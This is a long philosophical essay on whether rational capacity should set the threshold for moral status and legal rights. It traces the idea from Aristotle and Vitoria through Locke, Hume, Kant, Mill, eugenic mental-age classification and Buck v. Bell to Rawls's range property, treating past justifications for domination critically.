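# Rationality as a Threshold for Moral and Legal Rights

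## What it means to make rationality the test for rights

A rationality threshold is the minimum rational capacity a being must have to hold full moral status or a given legal right. Philosophers have used such thresholds to explain why an adult human has stronger claims than a rabbit. Lawmakers and judges have used them to decide who may vote, sign a contract or live without a guardian. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. A problem with it is that a threshold high enough to exclude every nonhuman animal is likely to exclude some humans too.

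Moral status means counting morally for one's own sake. If a dog has moral status, someone who kicks it wrongs the dog, not only its owner. Full moral status is the strongest set of moral protections, which most people think ordinary adult humans have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes theicentral protection as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help such a being and to treat it fairly. Act utilitarians, who judge each act by the total welfare it produces, have no direct use for the notion. The debate is mostly among people who think some beings have claims that a larger total benefit to others cannot simply override.

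The best-known rationality threshold comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. For Kant, the capacity to set one's own ends by practical reasoning gives a being dignity, and others must never treat such a being merely as a means. He allows no lesser moral status, so a being without this capacity has none. Later writers have often been less strict. The contemporary philosopher Jeff McMahan also ties full moral status to psychological capacities, but he holds that every being able to feel has some.

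### Kinds of rationality

Writers who make rationality the test for rights mean different capacities by it. The least demanding is the ability to work out how to get what one wants. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has this ability, and so do many animals.

Responding to reasons is harder. It means judging that something is worth wanting and letting that judgement guide one's actions. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished valuing a thing from merely preferring it. To value something is to think it good and worth defending, but a person can strongly prefer something without thinking this. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also judge that it is not worth having. A being with only cravings could be clever about satisfying them, but it could not experience the smoker's conflict between craving and judgement.

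Someone who grasps moral demands recognises that other people can make claims. They can act because of those claims and hold others to account in turn. Some philosophers think that only those who can owe duties can have claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that this condition would exclude infants, young children and some disabled adults. Such a test might also exclude psychopaths, who may plan well but be unmoved by moral reasons.

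Which beings qualify therefore depends a good deal on the capacity chosen, even before anyone sets a threshold. If fitting means to ends is enough, nearly all humans and many animals qualify. Hardly any animals and no newborns qualify if a being must grasp moral demands. Many philosophers also require self-consciousness, meaning awareness of oneself as someone who lasts through time. This is a separate attribute from practical reason, though the two are often mentioned together.

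### What the all-or-nothing criterion claims

An all-or-nothing rationality criterion combines three claims. First, a being below a certain level of rationality has none of the rights in question, even if it has some rationality. Second, everyone above that level has those rights fully and equally, so a brilliant reasoner has no more rights than someone who barely qualifies. The political philosopher John Rawls called an attribute that works this way a range property, by analogy with points in a circle, which are all equally inside it. Third, each being is judged by its own capacities, not by those typical of its species or group.

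People can accept any one of these claims without the others. In *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, Timmer (2023) pictured all the possible degrees of a capacity as a continuum made up of one or more ranges. Within a range, status may rise with capacity or stay flat. On this picture, a philosopher could keep the minimum and give up equality by letting status jump at a threshold and continue to rise after it. Another could keep equality and give up the minimum by treating the whole continuum as a single flat range, so that every being with any rationality at all has the same status.

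The individual test can also be separated from the other parts of the view. On the graded view that the philosopher Richard Arneson has described, status depends on each individual's exact level of capacity, with no minimum level and no equality of status. T. M. Scanlon keeps a threshold but applies it to the kind, extending moral protection to any being "of a kind that is normally capable" of responding to reasons. Mary Ann Warren takes a mixed view, in which all moral agents have the same highest status, however well they exercise their agency, while the status of other beings varies by degree.

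A being that falls below the rationality threshold for one set of rights may still have other rights, such as a right against cruelty. Only the all-or-nothing version of the threshold rules out an intermediate status, with more protection than animals or things have and less than full persons have.

### Four individuals on a ten-point scale

Nobody can measure rational capacity on a scale from one to ten, but suppose someone could. Ada scores 1, Ben 4, Cleo 6 and Dan 10. The threshold for full status is 5, and the middle tier runs from 3 up to 5. Under the graded rule, each point gives a tenth of full protection.

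| Individual | Score | All-or-nothing rule | Rule with a middle tier | Fully graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | None | None | One tenth |
| Ben | 4 | None | Intermediate | Four tenths |
| Cleo | 6 | Full | Full | Six tenths |
| Dan | 10 | Full | Full | Full |

Two points separate Ben from Cleo, and four separate Cleo from Dan. Under the all-or-nothing rule, only the smaller gap affects whether someone has rights. A defender of the rule has to explain both why rationality matters so much at 5 and why it stops mattering at 6. The defender must also justify putting the line at 5 rather than at 4 or 7. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises this objection against theories of this type.

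Ben loses less if there is a middle tier, and Timmer distinguished two versions of it. Ben might have fewer rights than Cleo, such as a right not to be made to suffer but no right not to be killed painlessly. Or he might have the same rights with less weight, so that they are more easily overridden when they conflict with the rights of others. Ada gains nothing under either version, and the middle tier adds a second line, at 3, that needs its own defence.

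The graded rule has no sharp cutoff, and it is the only one of the three that gives Ada any protection. But it makes Cleo's right not to be killed weaker than Dan's, and it would rank ordinary adults against one another in the same way. Most people would reject that outright, because they do not think murder is a lesser wrong when the victim is less intelligent.

All of this assumes the individual test. If the four belonged to a species whose typical adult scores 8, and each member were assigned that score, all four would have full status under the first two rules. The graded rule would also treat them alike, giving each eight tenths.

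### Protection and the authority to decide

So far "rights" has covered both protection from being harmed or used by others and authority to decide matters for oneself. A seven-year-old girl shows the difference. Most people think she has full moral status, and that nobody may put her through a dangerous experiment for the benefit of strangers. They also think her parents may take her to the dentist against her will.

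Lawyers mark the same difference with the terms legal personhood and legal capacity. Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights. Legal capacity is the ability to hold them and also to exercise them oneself, for example by contracting, consenting or voting. A newborn can inherit a house, which requires legal personhood, but cannot sell it, which requires legal capacity. The 1989 United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child draws a similar line. It recognizes every child's inherent right to life without conditions, but grants the right to express views freely only to a child "capable of forming his or her own views". A narrower term, competence, means the ability to make a particular decision well enough that others must let it stand.

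Many bad arguments confuse the question of who has authority to decide with the question of who is protected from harm. Evidence that a man cannot manage his money bears on whether he should have sole control of a bank account. It has no obvious bearing on whether doctors may experiment on him, because he can suffer whether or not he can manage money. Others make the reverse mistake and reason that a person with full moral status must have the final word on every decision, which would make the dentist's appointment a violation of the girl's rights. A rationality threshold is easier to defend for authority than for protection, because people need reason to make decisions but can be hurt without it.

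### Rights as choices and rights as interests

Whether the two questions can be kept separate depends partly on what a right is, and legal philosophers have two rival answers. Will theorists hold that a right is a protected choice that gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The owner of a computer has a right over it because she can forbid or permit others to touch it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights, calls the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". Interest theorists hold that a right protects some part of its holder's welfare. On their view, the owner has a right because ownership makes her better off, whether or not she ever exercises a choice about it.

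The two theories have very different results for someone who cannot choose. Under the will theory, every right is a form of control, so infants and comatose adults have no rights because they cannot control anyone's duties. Hart accepted this in a 1955 essay. Pomona College's course notes *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024) explain that he agreed people have duties not to mistreat babies and animals, but thought that talk of their "rights" added nothing to saying that we have those duties. The will theory is therefore less harsh than it sounds, but it treats all rights as a kind of authority, so protection for those who cannot choose has to rest on something other than rights.

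Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, thought that this result refuted the theory. In a 1976 essay, which Nino (1992) reprinted in the anthology *Rights*, he started from the claim that every child has a right to care and nurture from birth. Children have this right, he argued, although they cannot exercise the choices that the will theory requires. A convinced will theorist can instead conclude that children have no rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* observes. Both arguments are valid, so choosing between them depends on whether one is more confident of the theory or of the child's right. Most people are more confident of the child's right.

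Hart later replied that parents or guardians could exercise the choice for a child until the child can do so. This raises hard questions about who appoints the proxy, who enforces the proxy's duties, and what someone who has never made a choice would choose. The reply also relies on the expectation that the child will eventually make the choice, so it is weaker for adults who never will.

The interest theory can easily account for infants' rights, but it has trouble with cases where someone has a strong interest and no corresponding right. A man whose wife holds a winning lottery ticket, for example, has a strong interest in the payout but no right that the lottery pay her. The theory also leaves room for a rationality threshold. In Joseph Raz's version, a being has a right when it is capable of having rights and its well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. A rationality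 test could be part of the first condition. Interest theorists can also deny someone a particular right because of its content. A person who cannot choose may have welfare rights, such as a right to health care, but have no use for freedom rights, such as a right to vote.

### Who stands near the line

Intellectual disability is a clinical diagnosis that requires limited intellectual functioning, limited everyday skills and onset during development. It affects roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the population, according to *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death among adults*, an analysis of deaths in England. The National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015) classifies 85 per cent of cases as mild, 10 per cent as moderate, 3.5 per cent as severe and 1.5 per cent as profound. These figures imply that profound intellectual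 disability affects roughly 15 to 45 people in every 100,000.

People with mild intellectual disability learn more slowly than others and can live independently with a little support. Those with moderate disability can look after themselves with more support, travel to familiar places and learn basic safety. People with severe disability often understand speech but have few means of replying, and need daily help. Those with profound disability need round-the-clock care and have very limited communication. Few contemporary philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate disability have the attributes required for full moral status. On that view, about 95 per cent of people diagnosed with intellectual disability meet the threshold, and the dispute about status concerns some of the rest.

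Infants also fall below most rationality thresholds, but they normally develop the relevant capacities later. People with advanced dementia once had those capacities and have lost them. Dementia raises questions that lifelong disability does not, such as whether a person can keep a status after losing the capacities that conferred it, and whether the wishes they had when healthy should govern their care now.

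Some people lose their reason temporarily, through delirium or a coma from which they will wake. A theorist can let them keep their status by testing for the capacity to choose rather than the present ability. A mature adult has this capacity if she could choose in suitable circumstances, even if her mind is too disturbed to do so now. The distinction does not help infants meet the test, because a baby who will be able to choose in twenty years does not have that capacity now.

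### Radical cognitive disability and mistaken assessments

Philosophers usually argue about a group they define for the purpose: people with "radical cognitive disability", a lifelong lack of self-consciousness and practical reasoning. The term is not a clinical diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explain that "radical" replaces the more familiar "severe" and "profound" because those words classify test scores, and a low score does not prove that someone lacks these attributes. This definition lets philosophers ask what would follow if some human beings had no self-consciousness or practical reason, without first settling which actual people, if any, fit it.

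Eva Kittay, a philosopher who has written widely on disability, sees no reason to assume that anyone fits the definition. McMahan replies that because the brain develops gradually before and after birth, development has very probably stopped in some cases before the relevant capacities appeared. He is likely right, but we can't tell from his argument who these people are. Disability scholars also object that readers will apply the term to real people however it is defined. That is a fair prediction, and a reason to distinguish the stipulated group from everyone diagnosed with profound disability.

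Even well-meaning assessors find it difficult to tell who falls below a threshold. They can miss unusual forms of thinking, especially in people who do not speak, and neither behaviour nor brain activity reliably shows that a capacity is absent. IQ scores have a margin of error, and assessments can be biased. In the United States, Black children are about twice as likely as white children to be diagnosed with intellectual disability. Poverty probably explains much of the gap, but the National Academies report evidence that biased tests and diagnoses affect the rates even after accounting for poverty.

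How much a scoring mistake matters depends on the rule. If Ben's true score is 5 and an examiner records 4, the graded rule gives him four tenths of full protection instead of five tenths, so he loses a fifth of what he is due. Under the all-or-nothing rule, he loses all of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability suggests a strong presumption, perhaps one that no evidence could rebut, that every human being has full moral status, because observers tend to underestimate people with cognitive disabilities and wrongly denying someone full status does terrible harm. A more hopeful reason is that relatives and professionals who spend a long time with people who at first seemed unresponsive report discerning more and more of their wishes and moods, and people whom others treat as able to respond sometimes become able to. But a presumption that rests on the risk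 of error weakens as that risk falls. If tests were perfect, it would lapse, and excluding those who failed them would count as moral progress. The appeal to social response also gives little support for the moral status of an infant with anencephaly, who is born without the higher brain.

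## Partial reason as a ground for being ruled, from Aristotle to the sterilisation laws

A middle tier of rights would help people who would otherwise have none, but it might also give those above it an excuse to rule or use the people in it. This worry is called the domination objection. History is relevant to this objection because philosophers and lawmakers have often placed real people in such a tier on the ground that they had some reason but not enough, and many of those people were greatly harmed. The harm could have come from the middle category itself, from putting people in it who did not belong there, or from giving someone unchecked power over them.

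### Aristotle's natural slave

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He was replying to some Greeks who thought that slavery existed only by law and was therefore unjust. He argued that in any whole made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys. The soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, and humans rule tame animals, which are safer as a result. He concluded that a person who is as far below another as the body is below the soul is better off under a master.

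Aristotle's natural slave "participates in rational principle enough to apprehend, but not to have" it. Such a person can follow someone else's reasons but cannot work out what to do. Animals, in his view, act on instinct and cannot follow reasons at all. But he added that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, for bodily labour.

Later in the same book, Aristotle ranked the members of a household by their power to deliberate. The slave has none, a woman has it but "without authority", and a child has it in an immature form. A husband rules his wife as citizens rule one another, except that citizens take turns and he rules permanently. A father rules his children like a king, with affection. A master rules someone who belongs to him. Aristotle thought that master and slave share an interest because the slave is like a separate part of the master's body, but a shared interest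 of this kind does not mean that the master rules for the slave's benefit.

Aristotle's argument depends on the natural slave having partial reason. A creature with no grasp of reason could not carry out complicated orders, and Aristotle did not think a master could justly own someone fit for freedom. Few texts support the domination objection so directly.

Partial reason cannot fully explain why Aristotle thinks natural slaves can be owned, because he says children also have only partial reason and he calls them free. He thinks a child will learn to deliberate and a natural slave never will, but even a lifelong need for guidance is only a reason to have a guardian. To justify ownership, Aristotle also assumed that a person who benefits from direction can belong to whoever gives it.

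He also had no reliable way to tell who was a natural slave. He wrote that nature aims to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, and nobody can see a soul. Armies enslaved their captives regardless of ability, so even people of the highest rank could become slaves. Greeks found this embarrassing and reserved the word "slave" for barbarians. Aristotle also mentioned that rich masters leave their households to stewards. Stewards were often slaves themselves, and running a household requires deliberation.

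Under an all-or-nothing criterion, the natural slave would have been free if following reasons were enough to qualify, but classed with the animals if the test were the power to deliberate. Aristotle already described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war.

### Vitoria on reason and ownership

Eighteen centuries later, defenders of the Spanish conquests in America used Aristotle's argument against the people who lived there. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, examined it in a lecture that *Defending Empire*, a history of his school of thought, dates to January 1539. Salas (2024) describes a letter to his religious superior in which Vitoria expressed horror and disgust at the Spaniards' confiscation of property in Peru.

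Vitoria began *On the Indians Lately Discovered* with the case for dispossession. According to this argument, the Indians were natural slaves because they lacked the reason to govern themselves, and so they owned nothing, since slaves could not own property under Roman law. They had no masters before the Spaniards came, but the law let anyone take possession of an abandoned slave. Vitoria replied that the Indians held their lands peacefully, so anyone who wanted to take those lands had to show cause. The only causes he could think of were sin, unbelief, or a lack of reason. He rejected the first two and then turned to reason.

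Vitoria first asked whether ownership requires reason at all. A theologian he calls Conrad had held that it does not, because owning a thing means having the right to use it, and animals may use the grass. Vitoria answered that only a being that others can wrong has rights. Keeping a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, and taking grass from a stag is not theft. Following Thomas Aquinas, Vitoria added that only a being with the power of choice is master of its own acts, and that a being without this mastery can hardly be master of anything else.

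Vitoria did not apply this apparent rationality threshold to human beings. He thought that young children can own property before they have the use of reason, because they can inherit and nobody supposes that a guardian owns a ward's property. Children can also be wronged. A boy, he wrote, exists for his own sake, unlike a brute, which exists for the sake of another. The same seemed to him true of people who will never have the use of reason, since they too can be wronged, but he left it to lawyers to say whether they could own property under civil law.

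Something other than the use of reason must therefore separate the child from the stag. Vitoria answered that children already bear the image of God. Readers who do not share his theology need another answer, and philosophers still disagree about what it could be.

He waited until after all this to ask whether the Indians have reason, and he found that they do. They had orderly governments, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops, trade and a kind of religion, all of which require reason. They made no mistakes about things that are self-evident to everyone else. If they seemed stupid, he blamed a bad upbringing, and remarked that many Spanish peasants seemed little different from brutes.

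Vitoria then gave a better defence. Even if the Indians were as inept as people alleged, he said, they would still own their property. He read Aristotle as meaning only that people of weak mind need others to govern them, as sons need their parents, and not that cleverer people may seize their goods and sell them as slaves. This reading is generous, since Aristotle called the slave a possession, but Vitoria's defence does not depend on it. Unlike evidence of laws and workshops, which others can dispute with evidence of their own, a right that does not depend on passing the test protects people whatever the evidence shows.

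### Vitoria's case for ruling them anyway

Near the end of the lecture, Vitoria raised one more possible ground for Spanish rule. "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it," he said. On this argument, the Indians were not wholly without intelligence but came close, and so were unfit to run a proper state. The Spanish crown might therefore appoint governors and even new lords for them, in the Indians' own interests.

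Vitoria supported the argument with a thought experiment. If a disaster killed all the Indian adults and left only children, he argued, the Spanish crown would surely be right to take charge until the children grew up. If the adults really had no more sense than children, the crown could take charge of them too, and the duty to love one's neighbour might even require it. But he required Spanish rule to serve the Indians' welfare "and not merely" the profit of the Spaniards.

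He had earlier credited the Indians with laws, magistrates and workshops, but he now said that they had no proper laws or magistrates and no artisans. This low opinion came from people who had been among them, many of whom stood to gain from it. So the argument goes wrong largely by misclassifying the Indians.

The condition also has a serious gap, because Vitoria did not say who would judge whether the Indians were benefiting, when Spanish rule would end, or what the Indians could do if it harmed them. He even suggested that they might "in part be governed as slaves are". A child's guardian answers to a court and loses authority when the child comes of age, but the king of Spain was under neither limit.

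The lecture gives the domination objection some support, because a careful writer who had just defended the Indians' property then found a possible title to rule them in their supposed partial reason. But most of the grounds for conquest that he accepted had nothing to do with reason. He thought Spain could make war on the Indians, and in some cases seize their goods and depose their rulers, if they persisted in attacking peaceful Spanish traders, blocked the preaching of Christianity or sacrificed innocent people. He said the rights of war would be the same against Christians. Full and equal status would therefore not have protected the Indians from this argument, and a conqueror could have justified conquest without the middle category.

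People could admire Vitoria and still support empire. *Defending Empire* quotes the British lawyer Travers Twiss, who in 1856 praised Vitoria and a colleague for upholding the rights of the oppressed. Twiss was also paid to defend King Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

### Locke on guardians and their limits

John Locke gave guardianship some of the limits that Vitoria left out. In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he began from the premise that everyone has an equal right to natural freedom. He accepted that some people are older, wiser or more gifted than others, but held that superior talents give nobody authority over anyone else.

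Locke defined freedom as acting as one chooses within the law of nature, which people know through reason. He held that a law binds only those who can know it, so someone who does not yet have the use of reason is not under this law and cannot yet be left to live by his own judgement. Someone else must understand for him, and that person must also choose for him. Locke thought this arrangement expressed a child's freedom. He wrote that people are born free in the same way that they are born rational, in that they will have the use of both later.

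For most people, government by their parents ends at a certain age. English law presumed that people had enough understanding at twenty-one, so nobody had to examine each young person's mind. Locke held that those who never acquire enough reason to know the law remain under the care of others: "Lunatics and idiots are never set free from the government of their parents."

Under this all-or-nothing rule about authority, a son who passes the threshold is just as free as his father, even if his father is much cleverer. But children below the threshold are still protected. A father's command over them "reaches not their life or property", and he may not take what they have earned or what others have given them. He may make them work for their own subsistence if his circumstances require it. His power comes from his duty to care for them, so he loses it if he stops caring for them, and a foster-father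 who takes over acquires it.

Locke's account is the best evidence here against the domination objection, because it holds that more rational people have a duty to those with partial reason but no right to profit from carrying it out. The same principle could apply to any status between persons and things.

It is much less clear how anyone would enforce the limits. Locke relied on natural affection and thought there was little danger of parents being too harsh. That may be enough for most families, but it is less reassuring for an adult with a lifelong disability, who still has a guardian after turning twenty-one, and whose guardian may be a stranger or an institution.

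### Hume on rational creatures without power

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a case in which having reason does not secure rights. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume concluded that humans would have to treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would have no property that humans had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

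Hume's conclusion follows from his theory of what justice is for. He thought that rules of property exist because they are useful to people who live together, and that a society presupposes "a degree of equality". If one side can take whatever it wants and never suffer for it, rules that restrain it serve no purpose.

Hume's creatures are rational but have an intermediate status, with a claim to kindness but not to justice, because they cannot retaliate. Under a rationality threshold, they would have full rights however weak they were. A human infant, who is just as unable to retaliate but lacks reason, would gain no rights from such a threshold.

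Hume then turned from the imaginary creatures to real ones. He said that humans stand in this relation to animals, and left it to others to decide how much reason animals have. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them, and that Europeans had then thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that Hume thought the Europeans were wrong, but he did not explain why. He added that men in many nations held women in a similar slavery and let them own nothing, but that women could usually use their charm to gain a share of society's rights.

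In Hume's account of the Indians, Europeans had power before they came to believe in their own special standing. He offered only one sentence of history to support this. If he was right, though, the powerful would keep their power even if the middle category were abolished, although they would lose an excuse for using it.

### Kant's persons and passive citizens

Kant's moral theory gives dignity only to rational beings and has no middle category for partly rational beings. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, text reproduced by SparkNotes), he called rational beings "persons" and irrational beings "things". But he did not give people with equal dignity an equal say in government.

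In 1797 Kant divided citizens into active ones, who may vote, and passive ones, whom the law protects but who have no part in making it. Apprentices, domestic servants, minors and all women are passive. A private tutor is also passive, although a schoolteacher is active. A blacksmith in India who takes his tools to customers' houses is passive, while a European blacksmith who makes goods for public sale is active.

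Ranking people by intelligence would not produce this list, since a tutor may well be cleverer than a schoolteacher. Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, argues that Kant's passive citizens all depend for their survival on the authority of a private person. Davies distinguishes this from economic dependence, which many readers have thought Kant meant, by pointing out that a blacksmith in India might have more work than he can handle, and that a European blacksmith cannot live without customers either.

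On Davies's account, Kant's strongest reason for excluding dependants was a fear of corruption, because someone under a master's authority may put private interests ahead of the public good. Davies does not think this fear justifies the exclusion. In any case, it concerns power, not partial reason.

Kant held that passive citizens keep their freedom and equality as human beings, and that the laws must let people rise to active citizenship. He did not explain how a woman could do so. His theory rules out grades of dignity but leaves most adults as passive citizens, without a vote. Someone who wants to rule others needs to claim only that they are unsuited to a particular kind of authority, not that they have a lower moral status.

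People with radical cognitive disability have a much worse problem, because Kant's division between persons and things, read strictly, classes them as things. An intermediate status would be a large improvement for them.

### Mill's exception for "backward" societies

Kant called paternal government, which treats citizens as children, the most despotic kind of all. John Stuart Mill agreed that it was despotism but thought it was sometimes right. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended the principle that society may force a person to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He applied the principle only to human beings "in the maturity of their faculties", which leaves out children.

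Mill wrote that his principle of liberty leaves out "backward" societies for the same reason, because in them "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or legal childhood. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he wrote, provided that it aims to improve them and succeeds. He knew this kind of government from his 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

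Mill's comparison with childhood does not work. A six-year-old needs someone else to take charge because the child lacks experience and judgement that adults have. A society that Mill would call backward is full of adults, some of whom are raising children themselves. His exception puts a learned Indian judge in the same class as a small child because of where the judge lives.

Mill's test applied to groups, so he did not have to examine individuals. An individual test would have protected that judge and, with any threshold that ordinary British voters could meet, nearly every other adult under colonial rule. This is the clearest case in which an all-or-nothing criterion, honestly applied to each person, would have been better than what people actually had.

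Mill himself supplied a reason to distrust the exception. Earlier in the same chapter, he observed that where one class dominates, much of a country's morality comes from "its class interests, and its feelings of class superiority". His examples include planters and the people they enslaved, and men and women. The observation could also apply to colonial officials, since under his exception they decide both who is not ready for liberty and whether their despotism is improving their subjects.

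The domination objection fits Mill well, since he treated incomplete development as a justification for ruling people. Like Vitoria, he attached a condition to that rule, but he gave the people under the despot no means of enforcing it. If people had been classified truthfully, there would have been hardly anyone to rule, and an effective check would at least have made it possible to remove the despot.

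### Mental age and the "feeble-minded"

Mill had no way to measure the maturity of a mind, but in the early twentieth century some psychologists believed they had found one. The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had designed a test to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Henry Goddard, who ran the research department of an institution for "feeble-minded" children in New Jersey, brought it to the United States. The examiner set a series of tasks and compared the results with what average children could do at each age. An adult who did as well as an average nine-year-old had a "mental age" of nine.

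In 1910 Goddard proposed three grades of "feeble-mindedness", and the main American professional association in the field adopted them. He called the highest grade "moron", a name he coined from a Greek word for foolish.

| Grade | Mental age in adulthood |
|---|---|
| "Idiot" | Up to 2 |
| "Imbecile" | 3 to 7 |
| "Moron" | 8 to 12 |

Goddard worried most about the people in the highest grade. They could work, hold a conversation and pass for ordinary, so he thought them more likely than the others to have children and hand on what he took to be an inherited defect. He therefore saw people as more dangerous the closer they came to normal intelligence. This is odd for a graded status, which should give people more protection as their abilities increase.

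When the US Army tested its recruits during the First World War, the average white recruit scored a mental age of about thirteen, barely above the "moron" grade of feeble-mindedness. Either a very large part of the country was feeble-minded or the scale was wrong. In 1928 Goddard conceded that people in the "moron" grade, the highest in his classification, could improve with education and generally did not need to live in institutions.

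Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 classified people by description rather than by score. "Idiots" could not protect themselves from common physical dangers. "Imbeciles" were more capable but could not manage themselves or their affairs. "Moral imbeciles" had some mental defect along with strong criminal or vicious tendencies that punishment did not deter. The "feeble-minded" needed care, supervision and control, for their own protection or for that of others. This last definition is nearly circular, because it made people liable to control on the ground that they needed it.

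To detain someone, the authorities needed a diagnosis and also had to show one of several circumstances, such as neglect or a criminal conviction. Another was that a woman was receiving poor relief when she gave birth to an illegitimate child, which is evidence of her poverty and marital status but not of whether she could reason.

The Act provided for medical certificates, judicial orders and periodic review, but an order could last for a year and then be renewed for five years at a time. The authorities had detained Kathleen Rutty in her teens as a neglected "defective", and in 1956 the High Court ordered her release because they had no proper evidence of neglect. The Act was by then more than forty years old, and Parliament replaced it in 1959.

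Britain's experience counts both for and against the domination objection. The middle category gave officials the legal power to lock up people who had committed no crime. But Parliament never let them sterilise anyone by force, although British eugenicists wanted it and Britain's categories were much the same as America's. The treatment of people in the middle category depended heavily on what the law let others do to them.

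### Carrie Buck

Virginia's legislators passed a sterilisation act in 1924. They reasoned that many "defective persons" in state institutions would be a menace if released, but could support themselves if they were unable to have children. The act allowed the superintendent of an institution to petition its board for permission to sterilise a patient with a supposedly hereditary defect. The patient and a guardian received notice of the hearing, the patient could attend, and either could appeal through the Virginia courts.

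Carrie Buck was eighteen when her case came to trial. She was a patient at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, where her mother also lived, and she had a baby daughter. The Virginia courts found that all three were feeble-minded and approved Buck's sterilisation. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion upholding that decision, with one justice dissenting. He praised the legal procedure for its careful treatment of the patient's rights. He concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," after comparing the operation to compulsory vaccination.

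Very little of this was true. The legal historian Paul Lombardo, who investigated the case in the 1980s, found that Buck had done perfectly well at school. She said that a nephew of her foster parents had raped her, which would account for the pregnancy that officials took as a sign of defect. A social worker had testified that Buck's baby, Vivian, then a few months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Vivian later made the honour roll at her school, before dying at the age of eight. Buck had tested at a mental age of nine, so even on Goddard's scale she was not an "imbecile".

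The careful procedure was largely a sham too. Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and called no witnesses in her defence. She had a right to a hearing, counsel and an appeal, but nobody on her side used them. After the operation, the institution paroled her as a domestic worker to a family in Bland, Virginia, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Buck v. Bell*.

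Buck was not feeble-minded, but that fact is not an objection to the law itself. Even if her test score had been accurate and her mother and daughter had both had intellectual disabilities, the state would have had no right to sterilise her for the public benefit. A better examiner could have spared Buck and still had someone else sterilised.

Holmes wrote that the nation sometimes calls on its best citizens for their lives, so it would be strange if it could not ask for "lesser sacrifices" from people who sap its strength. He did not argue that Buck had a lower moral status. His reasoning implies that the public welfare can override anyone's rights, whatever their rational capacity, so it would also justify sterilising fully rational people if enough others stood to gain.

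Although Holmes took his principle from elsewhere, in practice who was sterilised depended on being classed as feeble-minded and living in an institution. Buck's lawyer objected that the law applied only to inmates and left alone the many similar people outside. Holmes dismissed this as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments", but the objection had force, because the superintendent had no authority over a woman with Buck's score who lived at home.

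*Buck v. Bell* gave the sterilisation movement "a constitutional blessing and an epigrammatic battle cry", a phrase Cohen quotes in *Imbeciles*. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the case, 31 states eventually had sterilisation programmes. These programmes sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. Most continued until the 1960s, and North Carolina's lasted until 1977. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision, although Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case describes it as "all but expressly abrogated" by later opinions.

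An all-or-nothing criterion could have protected Carrie Buck, but only if the threshold was low enough. She could work, give reasons and understand that someone had wronged her, so a threshold set at any of those abilities would have given her the same rights as the justices. But the people drawing the line in 1924 believed in Goddard's scale. If they had required a mental age of thirteen for full rights and granted none below it, Buck, who scored nine, would have had no right against sterilisation or anything else. Other patients in such institutions had far more severe disabilities, and some would have failed under almost any threshold, so they needed rights that did not depend on passing one.

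## Rawls's minimum and the challenge from Singer, 1971 to 1999

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known modern attempt to base equal rights on a threshold that nearly everyone passes. Within a few years, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer raised two difficulties for any such threshold. A threshold that admits every human being also admits some animals. And if superior reason ranks humans above animals, then it seems to rank some humans above others too.

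### The two moral powers

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, including how rich or talented they were. He called this imaginary situation the original position. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and allow economic inequalities only where they helped the worst off. This left open which beings the principles protect.

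In section 77 of the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) held that principles of justice protect moral persons, who have two capacities. The first is the capacity for a conception of their own good, which he understood as a rational plan of life. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a desire to act on principles of justice that is normally strong enough to affect what the person does. A woman who plans to open a bakery and would not cheat her business partner has both capacities, while a clever planner who could never care about fairness has only the first.

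Rawls required only a minimum capacity for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice. He held that no race or recognised group lacks the capacity for a sense of justice, and that only scattered individuals do. He treated any ability above the minimum as a talent like any other. An unusually impartial person might make a good judge and enjoy the benefits of the post, but has no more basic liberty than anyone else.

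Critics had objected that people are not equal in any natural ability, so no ability can be the basis of equal rights. Rawls replied with the idea of a range property, which he illustrated with a circle of radius 1. If the circle is centred at (0, 0), a point (x, y) is inside it when x² + y² is less than 1. The sum is 0.02 for (0.1, 0.1) and 0.98 for (0.7, 0.7), so both points are inside. Neither is more inside than the other, although one is near the centre and the other near the edge. The point (0.8, 0.8) has a sum of 1.28 and is outside.

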